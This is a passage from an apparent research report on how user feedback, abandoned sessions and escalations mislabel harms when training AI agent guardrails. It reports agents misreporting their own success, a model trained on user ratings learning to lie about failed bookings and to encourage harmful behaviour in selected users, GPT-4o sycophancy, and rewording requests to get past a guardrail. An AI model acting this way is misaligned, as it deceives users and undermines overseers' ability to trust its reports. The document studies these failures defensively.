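Asking less often would help in two ways. Users might read more of what they see, and if the developer drops the prompts least likely to matter, a larger share of the rest will concern real danger. With the same likelihood ratio of 4.5, a denied action has a 19% chance of being dangerous if one prompt in 20 concerns a dangerous action, but only a 0.45% chance if one in 1,000 does.

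One hospital's results suggest that people barely notice minor prompts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital chose the level according to the type of problem, so the level does not explain the whole difference. Doctors have little choice but to comply with mandatory alerts, so their responses to these alerts reveal little about their own judgement and also make poor training data.

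Users seem to pay more attention to prompts about plans than to prompts about single actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual permissions. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the intended result in words the user can compare with the request. In the earlier example, a plan that included "delete old branches from the server" would have given the user a chance to object before the agent built its command. But many rejections are probably about design, which people settle during planning, so the higher rate does not mean that users find 13 times as many dangers. A rejected plan may also contain nine good steps and one bad one, which the user would have to mark. And no plan includes the actions an agent improvises later, when a step fails or a web page misleads it.

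The easiest improvement is to ask users why they said no. People seldom volunteer a reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejected code changes in its sample. A short menu after each denial could offer reasons such as "this is dangerous", "this is not what I asked for" and "I will do it myself". Suppose users choose the first for half of the dangerous requests they deny and for 1% of the safe ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, they would mark about seven dangerous requests and 30 safe ones as dangerous. The chance that a request is dangerous would rise from 0.45% among all denials to about 18% among those marked dangerous, which is still too low for an automatic label but high enough to justify expert review.

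Hospitals have found that people resent being asked for reasons too often. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense characters. Comments can still be useful in bulk. *Why do users override alerts?* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center removed entries such as "n/a" and "ok", then used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments and find ways to improve eight alerts.

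Those doctors had to explain why they were going ahead, and they went ahead most of the time. An agent's user would have to explain only denials, which are about three requests in 100. The user would also have a motive to answer well, because the agent can use the reason to choose its next step. The same menu could ask whether the user is refusing this one action or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. The menu would not help with the dangerous requests that users approve, which at the testers' rate would be 86 of every 100 dangerous requests.

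## What abandoned sessions and escalations record

Many sessions end without a correction or a denial. Suppose the agent from the earlier example reports that it has deleted the old branches, and the user never writes back. The user may be satisfied, may have given up on the agent and gone to sort out the branches by hand, may have been interrupted, or may have lost work on the server without knowing it. The log ends with the same message in all four cases.

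Counting such sessions as successes can miss errors that the user hasn't noticed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a call-centre rubric with a similar rule, which tells graders not to mark a worker down if the customer shows no sign of dissatisfaction at the end of the call. A customer who has just been wrongly told that a refund is on its way would show no dissatisfaction.

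*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines 67 episodes in which people got shopping advice from an AI system. In 49 of them the user wrote nothing further on the subject, and in the other 18 the user never said whether they had bought anything. The paper treats all 67 outcomes as unknown, not as a sales rate of zero. The developer of a guardrail can likewise leave an abandoned session unlabelled until other evidence shows how it ended.

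### Searches that end without a click

Search engines had this problem long before agents did. Their developers treated a click as a success and a search with no click and no follow-up as a failure. These signals became less reliable once results pages began to show weather forecasts, exchange rates and phone numbers, because a user who has already read the answer has no reason to click. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) used the term "good abandonment" for abandoned searches in which the results page itself met the user's need.

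Researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from Google's logs, counting a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The answer was yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned mobile searches in the United States and 31.8% of those from PCs. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for PCs in Japan.

These are upper bounds, because a search such as "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" counts as potentially good even though Google's page did not give the fare. When the researchers checked the results pages, they found a clear or possible answer for 70% of the potentially good mobile searches and 56% of the PC searches. They still had to guess what each user wanted, and could not find out whether the user left satisfied.

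*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) reports a study in which people gave their reasons at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction.

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to tell good abandonment from bad automatically. Sixty people looked up simple facts on a phone, such as the score in a recent game, and rated how satisfied they were. The classifier used their swipes, how long each answer stayed on the screen, and whether they reworded the query. It correctly classified about 75% of 461 abandoned searches. That was only about 7 percentage points better than calling every abandonment bad, since 68% of these searches had left the user dissatisfied.

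The opposite rule, which counts a search as a success if the user neither clicks nor rewords it, scored 61%. Fewer than half of the searches it counted as successes really were. In a second test, on about 3,500 searches from a digital assistant's logs, the classifier scored 68%, compared with 55% for counting every search as a failure and 53% for the opposite rule. Paid judges labeled these searches, and the first two judges of each search agreed only 73% of the time.

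This problem is harder with agents. Someone who looks up a score usually knows whether they found it, but someone who asks an agent to delete old branches may not know which ones it deleted. Even a perfect classifier of satisfaction would label a user as satisfied if they had not yet discovered a harm.

### When a session is over

The developer also has to decide how long a silence must last to count as the end of a session. Google's researchers waited 24 hours, while Amazon's work on its voice assistant Alexa, described below, used 45 seconds. Companies that serve customers by text message face the same choice. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) explains that when customers leave without saying so, it is hard to measure how many give up and how long they are willing to wait. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov,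 2026), a paper on predicting when a chat has ended, notes that closing a chat too early can lead to costly repeat contacts and closing it too late wastes staff time.

Closing a session too early can also produce a wrong label for training a guardrail. If a user writes the next morning to ask where a branch has gone, the complaint may be recorded in a new session while the old one stays labeled a success. Linking sessions that involve the same files or accounts would catch some of these cases.

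Predicting that people will leave may be easier than finding out why. In *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions*, Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) studied disengagement at Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message. They found that slow replies and short messages from the texter predicted disengagement, but left the reasons for it to future work.

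### Learning from people who try again

An abandoned or escalated session is more informative if the user tried again first. Rephrasing is a type of correction, and people do it a lot with voice assistants, which often mishear them. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) used rephrasing to repair Alexa's mistakes without human labels.

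The researchers divided three months of logs from millions of customers into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than 45 seconds passed between requests. Alexa's existing software converted each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me", so the researchers could pool statistics across different wordings of the same request. They labeled a session a failure if the user's last word was something like "stop", or if Alexa could not carry out the last request and the user left. They counted every other session as a success.

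The researchers treated the sessions as paths through a network in which each interpretation leads to other interpretations, to success or to failure. For a request s and a possible replacement t, they calculated

score(t) = (expected number of visits to t in a session that starts at s) × (probability that t leads directly to success)

If the highest-scoring replacement beat the original request, Alexa substituted it automatically the next time someone made that request. Suppose 100 people say "play maj and dragons", which always fails. Sixty give up and 40 try "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time. The replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the original scores 0, so Alexa starts to play Imagine Dragons for everyone who makes the original request, including people who would have given up.

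Human annotators checked 5,679 of the replacements and judged 93.4% to be accurate. In a live comparison lasting over two weeks, the system reduced the rate of failed interactions by more than 30%. A separate model decided which interactions had failed, so this figure depends on that model's accuracy. Three months after launch, replacements that made things significantly better outnumbered those that made things significantly worse by about 12 to 1.

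Some of the bad replacements came from people who had settled for something else. Alexa learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*. The researchers suggest that the original request had failed for a while, so users asked for something similar, and those sessions were logged as successes.

The system's replacements also changed the feedback it learned from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, describe how a misheard request begins to look successful once a good replacement is in place. The model then drops the replacement, users start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats. If the model instead attributes every result to the replacement, a bad replacement can make a good request look faulty. They weighted each replacement by the probability that it did better than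 leaving the request alone. The older model got worse as it retrained on new feedback, while the new one improved and reduced failures by a further 23% to 31% across six languages.

The method would be risky for a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail stops an agent from emailing a client's file, and the user rewords the request until the email goes through. The session ends without a complaint, so a system like Alexa's would record a success and learn that the blocked request and the allowed one are equivalent. That is the right lesson if the block was a mistake, but if the block was correct, the system has learned a way around the guardrail. Telling the two cases apart requires judging whether the original block was correct.

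### Sessions missing from the record

SWE-chat misses sessions in which the user committed nothing, so some abandoned sessions never enter the record. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could affect the mean success score. A language model had rated the success of each captured session from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. They reasoned that if a share *a* of all sessions were missing and each deserved a score of zero, the true mean would be (1 − *a*) × 73.2.

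| Share of all sessions missing | Mean success score |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the real share of missing sessions, and scoring them all zero is harsh. Understanding existing code is the most common specific purpose of prompts in SWE-chat, at 18.2%, and a user who asks a question, gets a good answer and commits nothing has abandoned a session that succeeded. If 20% of sessions were missing and their average score should have been 50, including them would lower the mean only to 68.6.

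Rates of serious harm are more sensitive to missing sessions because they are low. Suppose one captured session in 1,000 contains a serious harm. If 20% of sessions are missing and one in 100 of those contains such a harm, the true rate is 2.8 in 1,000, nearly three times the rate in the log. A higher rate among missing sessions is plausible, since an agent that destroys a user's work may leave nothing worth committing. A developer who runs the agent can avoid much of the problem by recording when each session starts, whether or not the user keeps the result.

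### Asking for a human and what the human finds

An escalation event records only the request or decision to bring in a human. The outcome, which is what that human found and did, is a separate record. Because a person takes over the case, the event alone looks like stronger evidence than it is.

Suppose three customers of an online shop ask its AI agent for a human. The agent sent the first customer's refund to somebody else's card. It correctly refused the second customer a refund because the shop's policy forbids it. The third customer has no complaint but prefers talking to people. All three requests count as the same event, an escalation, so a guardrail trained on it would learn to block the correct refusal along with the misdirected refund. A staff member can tell the cases apart by checking the customers' accounts.

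The staff member may give the second customer a refund anyway, as a gesture of goodwill. That does not make the agent's refusal wrong, because staff may have discretion that the agent lacks. To produce a safety label, the staff member has to record which tool call caused the problem and whether the policy allowed it at the time, not just "resolved" or "refund issued".

*SCOPE* (2026) includes a check that separately determines whether the conversation warranted an escalation and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with a human. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts as connecting them, but giving out a phone number does not. The check can therefore find customers who needed a human and did not get one. Because it relies on the conversation, it would miss a misdirected refund that nobody has mentioned.

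The human's finding also depends on the information passed on with the case. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes commercial products that pass on the conversation history or, in the case of Intercom's Fin, an AI-generated summary, but notes that these features do not test whether the person receiving the case understands it. A summary can also repeat the agent's errors, and one of the most common complaints about coding agents was that they misreported their own work. According to survey data in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers strongly dislike transfers without any context. Staff then have to rely on the customer's account, which covers only what the customer noticed. The list of tool calls and their results is the most useful information to hand over for labelling.

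### Who escalates, and when

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened after escalations at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent on standard cases, while 345 others handled all their cases themselves. The researchers matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat that a human had handled from the start, then compared customer ratings and how often customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

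| Why a human took over | Share of agent's chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | None detected | None detected |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor decided to step in | 12.3% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No human took over | 35.0% | None detected | −0.86 |

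The fall of 3.2 points in repeat contacts could be due to chance. The other large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not have caused all of them. Matching could not account for how easily a customer gets frustrated, so some customers in the second row might also have been unhappy if a human had served them.

An algorithm triggered about 81% of the escalations, so Alibaba could change its escalation rate by adjusting the algorithm, without any change in the agent's behaviour. Supervisors had limited reason to step in themselves, because they received the same pay for a standard chat whether they took it over or left it to the agent, and workers in the experiment were handling about three chats at once.

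Delay seems to have made the outcomes worse. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in a chat, whereas supervisors stepped in much earlier. After a late takeover, workers sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, against about 10 for the other escalations) and did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these cases as hard to rescue. A bad outcome may therefore reflect the agent's original mistake, the late takeover, or the worker's reduced effort. To label the agent's action, a developer needs to look at the moment the agent took it, not at how the customer felt by the end.

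Ratings and repeat contacts also disagree as measures of quality. Customers served by the agent alone gave much lower ratings than those served by humans, but they were no more likely to make contact again. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. Only 17% of all chats in the experiment received a rating, while 43% led to a repeat contact. Repeat contact is also a more direct sign of whether the problem was solved, but neither measure shows whether the agent did anything unsafe.

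### Targets for keeping cases away from staff

Companies often use chatbots to keep cases away from staff, because each case staff don't handle saves money. This is called deflection, and a manager can set a target for it. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) calls it a common misconception that a high handoff rate means the AI has failed, and argues that a timely handoff can be a sign of good design. A deflection target discourages every handoff, including those that would have exposed a dangerous action.

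Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a week and 300 customers ask for a human. Staff take all 300 and find that the agent made a harmful mistake in 30. The company then limits escalations to 15% of cases, and the agent starts answering half of these requests with a link to a help page. If it chooses them at random, staff now see 150 cases and find 15 mistakes. The agent looks twice as safe in the record, though it makes as many mistakes as before. A guardrail trained on this record would treat the other 15 mistakes as undisputed actions.

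Real deflection is unlikely to be random. Customers with the time and confidence to insist will reach a human more often, so the confirmed mistakes will come disproportionately from them. A company can limit this bias by logging every request for a human, including those the agent does not grant, and by having staff review a random sample of the deflected cases.

The table below lists what would help a developer interpret each kind of ending.

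| What the log contains | Possible causes | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves after the agent reports success | Satisfied, interrupted, or harmed without knowing it | Inspection of the files or accounts the agent changed; later reversal of the changes; a return about the same problem |
| User leaves after a failure or a block | Gave up, did the job by hand, or no longer needed it | Whether the user later carried out the same action; a one-question survey on leaving |
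| User rewords a request, then stops | New wording worked, user settled for a substitute, or user got around the guardrail | Comparison of the first and last actions; a reviewer's verdict on the original block |
| Session started but no work saved | User only had a question, rejected the work, or lost it | A full log kept whether or not the user saves anything; a check for deleted files |
| User asks for a human | Agent made a mistake, agent correctly refused, or user prefers people | The staff member's finding about each tool call and the policy at the time |
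| Monitoring algorithm calls in a human | Task too hard, user frustrated, or algorithm too sensitive | The trigger and its threshold; the staff member's finding; a sample of cases it did not escalate |
| No human takes over | Agent solved the problem, deflected the user, or made a mistake nobody noticed | Requests for a human that the agent did not grant; contact through other channels; expert review of a random sample |

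## Harms that draw no complaint

A silent harm is one that draws no correction, denial, complaint or report from the user. In the invented week, 18 of the 20 dangerous calls that the guardrail let through were silent. The reporting probability, the chance that the user notices and reports a harm of a given kind, was therefore 10%. Users miss some kinds of harm far more often than others, and a guardrail trained on complaints will learn little about those kinds. The low reporting probability would matter less if users missed harms at random, because the two reported cases would then resemble the other 18.

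### Five reasons for silence

Often the user cannot see the harm. Suppose someone asks an agent for a chart of customer spending, and the agent uploads the whole customer list to a public website that draws charts. The user gets a good chart and has no reason to read the tool calls. The agent's account of its work can make the harm even harder to see. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

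Sometimes the user can see everything the agent did but lacks the skill to recognise the danger. A shop owner asks an agent to build an order form, and the agent writes code that puts whatever a customer types straight into a database command. An attacker could use the form to read or delete other people's orders. The owner can look at every line of the code and test the form repeatedly, and it will still seem to work.

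Users discover other harms too late. For example, an agent that is freeing up disk space might delete some old backups that nobody needs until a disk fails four months later. The user will probably complain then, but perhaps only to a colleague, or to the agent in an unrelated session.

The agent may also harm someone other than its user. For example, a recruiter's agent might send applicants' files to an outside screening service without their consent, which gets the recruiter a shortlist sooner. The applicants lose some privacy, but they don't use the agent and may never find out what it did.

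Finally, users may like the behaviour that causes the harm. Suppose a developer with a deadline asks an agent to get a release out, and the agent switches off a security check that keeps failing. The release goes out on time and the developer thanks the agent, so the log contains praise for a dangerous action, much as chatbot users praised answers to improper requests.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A clearer display of tool calls might have alerted the person who wanted a chart, but it would not have helped the shop owner. If the developer waited six months before labelling each session, it might learn about the missing backups, but probably not about the applicants' files. More feedback would not help where users like the harmful behaviour.

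### Failures that chatbot users let pass

Measuring how many failures users miss requires someone other than the user to look for them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to search 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, whether or not the user had reacted to them. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error, a missed intention or a repeated request. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to classify each conversation by whether it contained a failure and whether the user had responded to it.

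In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of having noticed anything wrong. In 12%, the user corrected the chatbot, complained or asked again. In the other 9%, the user caught one problem and missed another. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different annotation method and about 169,000 conversations, the share with no such sign was 78%.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. Three are much more common than the rest:

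- The walkaway: the conversation ends with the user's problem unsolved, and the user simply stops writing.
- The silent mismatch: the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant.
- The confidence trap: the chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.

The agent that deleted branches on the server, when the user meant the local copies, would be a silent mismatch if the user never checked. The other archetypes include conversations that drift off topic, repeat without making progress or contain contradictions, and a catch-all for failures that fit no pattern.

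The 79% partly reflects how people used WildChat. Many of its conversations consist of one user message and one answer (63.5% in the sample for the earlier version). Someone who leaves after one answer writes no later message that could contain an objection, so almost any failure in such a conversation counts as invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share was 50%. This lower figure is a better guide to agents, since a typical coding session has about four turns.

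The figures also depend on the models' judgement. Potts and Sudhof compared the labels that two models gave to the same conversations. When the models worked from the tags alone, they agreed closely on the type of failure (kappa 0.84), but models that start from the same tags share any errors in them. When the models had only the conversation, kappa fell to 0.62 overall and 0.46 for the "invisible" label. For the walkaway, a form of abandonment and the most common archetype, it was 0.16.

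The judge's false alarms tend to inflate the share of invisible failures. When a model marks a good answer as a failure, the user had nothing to complain about, so the mistake usually counts as an invisible failure. Tang and colleagues could discard any episode without a visible objection, but Potts and Sudhof could not, because they were looking for failures without objections. If half of their invisible failures were false alarms and all the other failures were genuine, the invisible share would fall from 79% to 65%, still a clear majority.

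The judge can also miss failures because it reads only the conversation. It might detect the unsafe code in the shop owner's order form, but it could not detect a problem with backups that someone will need in four months. Most of the failures it does find, however, are not the kind of harm a guardrail is meant to prevent. An answer that misses the point usually only wastes the user's time. The study is therefore evidence of how readily people object, but it does not measure how often agents cause harm that draws no complaint.

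WildChat's older conversations come from models that are now obsolete, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer ones. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. The vast majority of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers. However, the share of answers tagged as giving more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% with the original model to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A chatbot that does this gives a longer answer, but an agent that does it takes actions outside its task. These figures are not very reliable, because models hardly agreed on when to apply the tag (kappa 0.10).

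Visible failures were most typical of software development, where users can run the code and many know enough to judge it. Most of the public evidence on how users correct agents also comes from software development. People who use agents for writing, research or personal errands may object less often, so a developer who assumes they complain as readily as programmers could underestimate how much goes wrong.

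### Skilled users complain more

Complaints also depend on who is using the system. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the user's fluency with AI at one of four levels in each of about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The ratings were based on behaviour such as refining a request over several messages or passively accepting the first answer. The researchers looked for failures with the same method as before.

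Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. But the most fluent users also had more failures, in 64% of their conversations against 24%. Combining these figures gives the number of conversations of each type:

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure, and the user reacted | 3 | 38 |
| Failure, and the user did not react | 21 | 14 |
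| User reacted to one failure and missed another | Under 1 | 12 |
| No failure found | 76 | 36 |

The most fluent users let at least one failure pass in about 26 of every 100 conversations, compared with 21 for the least fluent. This is probably because they attempt harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. They also report far more, producing about 13 times as many visible failures per 100 conversations as the least fluent users.

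Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers measured fluency. A user who questions answers and asks for changes gets a high fluency rating, and those same messages make a failure visible. More fluent users still had more visible failures in a statistical model that controlled for conversation length, task difficulty and subject, but those controls do not remove the overlap between the two measures. In the same model, harder tasks were associated with less visible failures, which is a concern for agents that do work their users could not do themselves.

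The result matters for training data even if fluency only measures how ready users are to object. Highly fluent users made up a small part of the sample, but each of their conversations was much more likely to yield a complaint. If agent users behave the same way, a guardrail trained on complaints will be trained mostly on the tasks that fluent users take on. Beginners may face different dangers, such as pasting a password into a request or accepting an agent's offer to make a private folder public, and the log would contain few objections to either.

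### Security flaws in the code that users accept

SWE-chat includes some evidence on harms that users did not complain about, and this evidence does not rely on a language model's output. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for known patterns of weakness, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new weaknesses in the files each commit changed and compared sessions by how much of the committed code the agent had written.

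| Who wrote the committed code | New security findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| The human wrote all of it | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent both wrote some | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent wrote more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

When the agent wrote nearly all the code, a new security finding appeared about once in every 2,100 lines, compared with once in 8,300 lines for human-only code. Yet users pushed back after roughly 46% of the agent's turns in all three groups. If they had been reacting to these weaknesses, they should have objected more in the sessions that produced more of them. Users who left the coding to the agent were still paying attention, but apparently not to security.

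This comparison is indirect, because pushback is measured per turn and the findings per line. Baumann and colleagues did not check whether users had complained about the weaknesses that Semgrep found. Also, not every finding is a real vulnerability. Two of Semgrep's rules account for 46% of the findings. The more common rule, with 33%, flags projects whose automated build process fetches an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later attach to different code. Attackers who take over the component can run their own code in every project that uses the label. Until that happens, nothing goes wrong, so a user has no reason to complain. The other rule, with 13%, flags file paths that a program builds without checking them, which may let an outsider reach files they should not see.

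The agent may not be the only cause of the difference. People may let an agent write everything for certain types of project, or when they know too little to write the code themselves. They also committed 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote everything, compared with 55.9% when both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. They also cite an earlier experiment in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. If the same is true of people who use agents, their satisfaction is not evidence that the code is safe.

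### Behaviour that users reward

When users like something harmful that an agent is doing, they may rate it as good instead of just failing to complain, so the developer gets wrong labels as well as missing ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model can learn from such ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again.

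In one scenario, the model was a travel-booking agent whose booking tool returned an error. The simulated users tended to give a bad rating if the agent admitted that something had gone wrong. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and the users rewarded this because they could not see the tool calls. In some conversations, the agent acted as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

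In another scenario, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background details. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

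Williams and colleagues also tried to repair the training data by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the agent had behaved harmfully. In the booking scenario, this stopped the agent from lying about its bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder to detect. A guardrail trained on the same ratings could face a similar problem. As the agent learned to hide its failures, the guardrail's developer would lose the complaints that might have exposed them.

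These models were small, and the researchers tested them without real users, in scenarios chosen because they expected trouble. About five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

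The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change had contributed. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

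OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. Monitoring after the release included feedback from a much larger group of users, which helped to reveal the fault that the trial feedback had concealed. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

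OpenAI also noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The trouble came mainly from treating approval as evidence of quality. A guardrail developer could likewise use complaints to find cases for review without treating praise as proof that an action was safe.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified them by whether they could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values, which the paper calls disempowerment potential. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in fewer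 than 1% of conversations about software.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of risk. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, in some cases an elaborate theory that they were under surveillance. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

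These two groups differ in whether the user had recognised the harm. People who had come to believe something false mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating. The classifier identified regretted actions largely from what users wrote afterwards, such as "it wasn't me", so these users already knew that something had gone wrong. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that no harm occurred, although a low rating is good evidence of a harm that the user has understood.

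The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Users may have liked these conversations for some other reason, such as a warm tone. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers.

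Some of these conversations also harmed people other than the user. The chatbot called users' partners abusive or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side, and some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators based on what it said. These people had no way to rate the chatbot's responses. An agent with access to email could send the accusation itself, and a guardrail trained on the user's ratings would probably learn to allow it.

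### Why complaints favour a looser guardrail

Most of the reasons for silence apply to false allows and rarely to false blocks. When a guardrail stops a safe action, the user usually notices at once, knows what they wanted to do and is the person harmed by the block. Some false blocks still draw no complaint, because the user lets it go or the agent finds another way to do the job. In the invented week, users objected to 25% of the false blocks but only 10% of the false allows.

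Suppose the organisation counts a false block as one unit of damage and a false allow as 40. The 20 false allows then do 800 units of damage and the 400 false blocks do 400, so dangerous actions are the bigger problem and the guardrail should probably be stricter. Now suppose the developer has an expert review every complaint and keep only the justified ones. The two reported false allows account for 80 units and the 100 reported false blocks for 100. Judging by these figures, false blocks are the bigger problem and the guardrail should be looser. Every label behind this conclusion is correct, and the error comes entirely from leaving out the cases that nobody reported.

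Whether a change is worthwhile also depends on how many errors of one kind the developer must accept to avoid errors of the other. Suppose a stricter setting would halve the false allows and increase the false blocks by half, while a looser one would do the reverse. If users go on reporting 10% of false allows and 25% of false blocks, the costs are:

| Setting | False allows | False blocks | True cost | Cost of reported errors |
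|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 30 | 200 | 1,400 | 170 |
| Current | 20 | 400 | 1,200 | 180 |
| Stricter | 10 | 600 | 1,000 | 190 |

The stricter setting causes the least actual harm but the most reported harm. A developer who tried all three settings and chose the one with the fewest justified complaints, properly weighted for severity, would pick the most harmful one.

This happens because uneven reporting changes the weight that the organisation chose. Its effective value is

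effective weight = chosen weight × (reporting probability of false allows ÷ reporting probability of false blocks)

which here is 40 × (10% ÷ 25%) = 16. With these three settings, a stricter guardrail is worthwhile only if a false allow counts for more than 20 false blocks. The organisation's chosen weight of 40 is above that line, and the effective weight of 16 is below it.

The organisation can choose the weight of 40, but the developer cannot work out the two reporting probabilities from the log, because the log does not show which errors went unreported. These probabilities also vary by kind of action. If users reported only one in 100 of the false allows that harm other people, such as the leak of the applicants' files, the effective weight for those actions would be 1.6. The guardrail would then give less weight to exposing a stranger's private records than to two unnecessary interruptions.

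## Correcting for what users never saw

People click only on search results they notice, so a good result far down the page gets few clicks, much as a harm out of the user's sight gets few reports. Researchers have spent two decades measuring this bias and trying to remove it, usually by giving extra weight to the clicks that were least likely to happen. A guardrail developer who knew how likely users were to report each kind of harm could correct a log of complaints in the same way.

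### What people look at and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find New York's tallest mountain. In the first experiment, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. They looked much less at results below the sixth, which usually required scrolling.

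The first result might have drawn extra clicks because it was better, or because the students trusted Google's order. To find out, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students in a second experiment, and had judges compare the results without knowing their order. When the judges preferred the result listed first, students who clicked on only one of the two chose it 34 times out of 36. When the judges preferred the one listed second, students still chose the first 15 times out of 24. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias.

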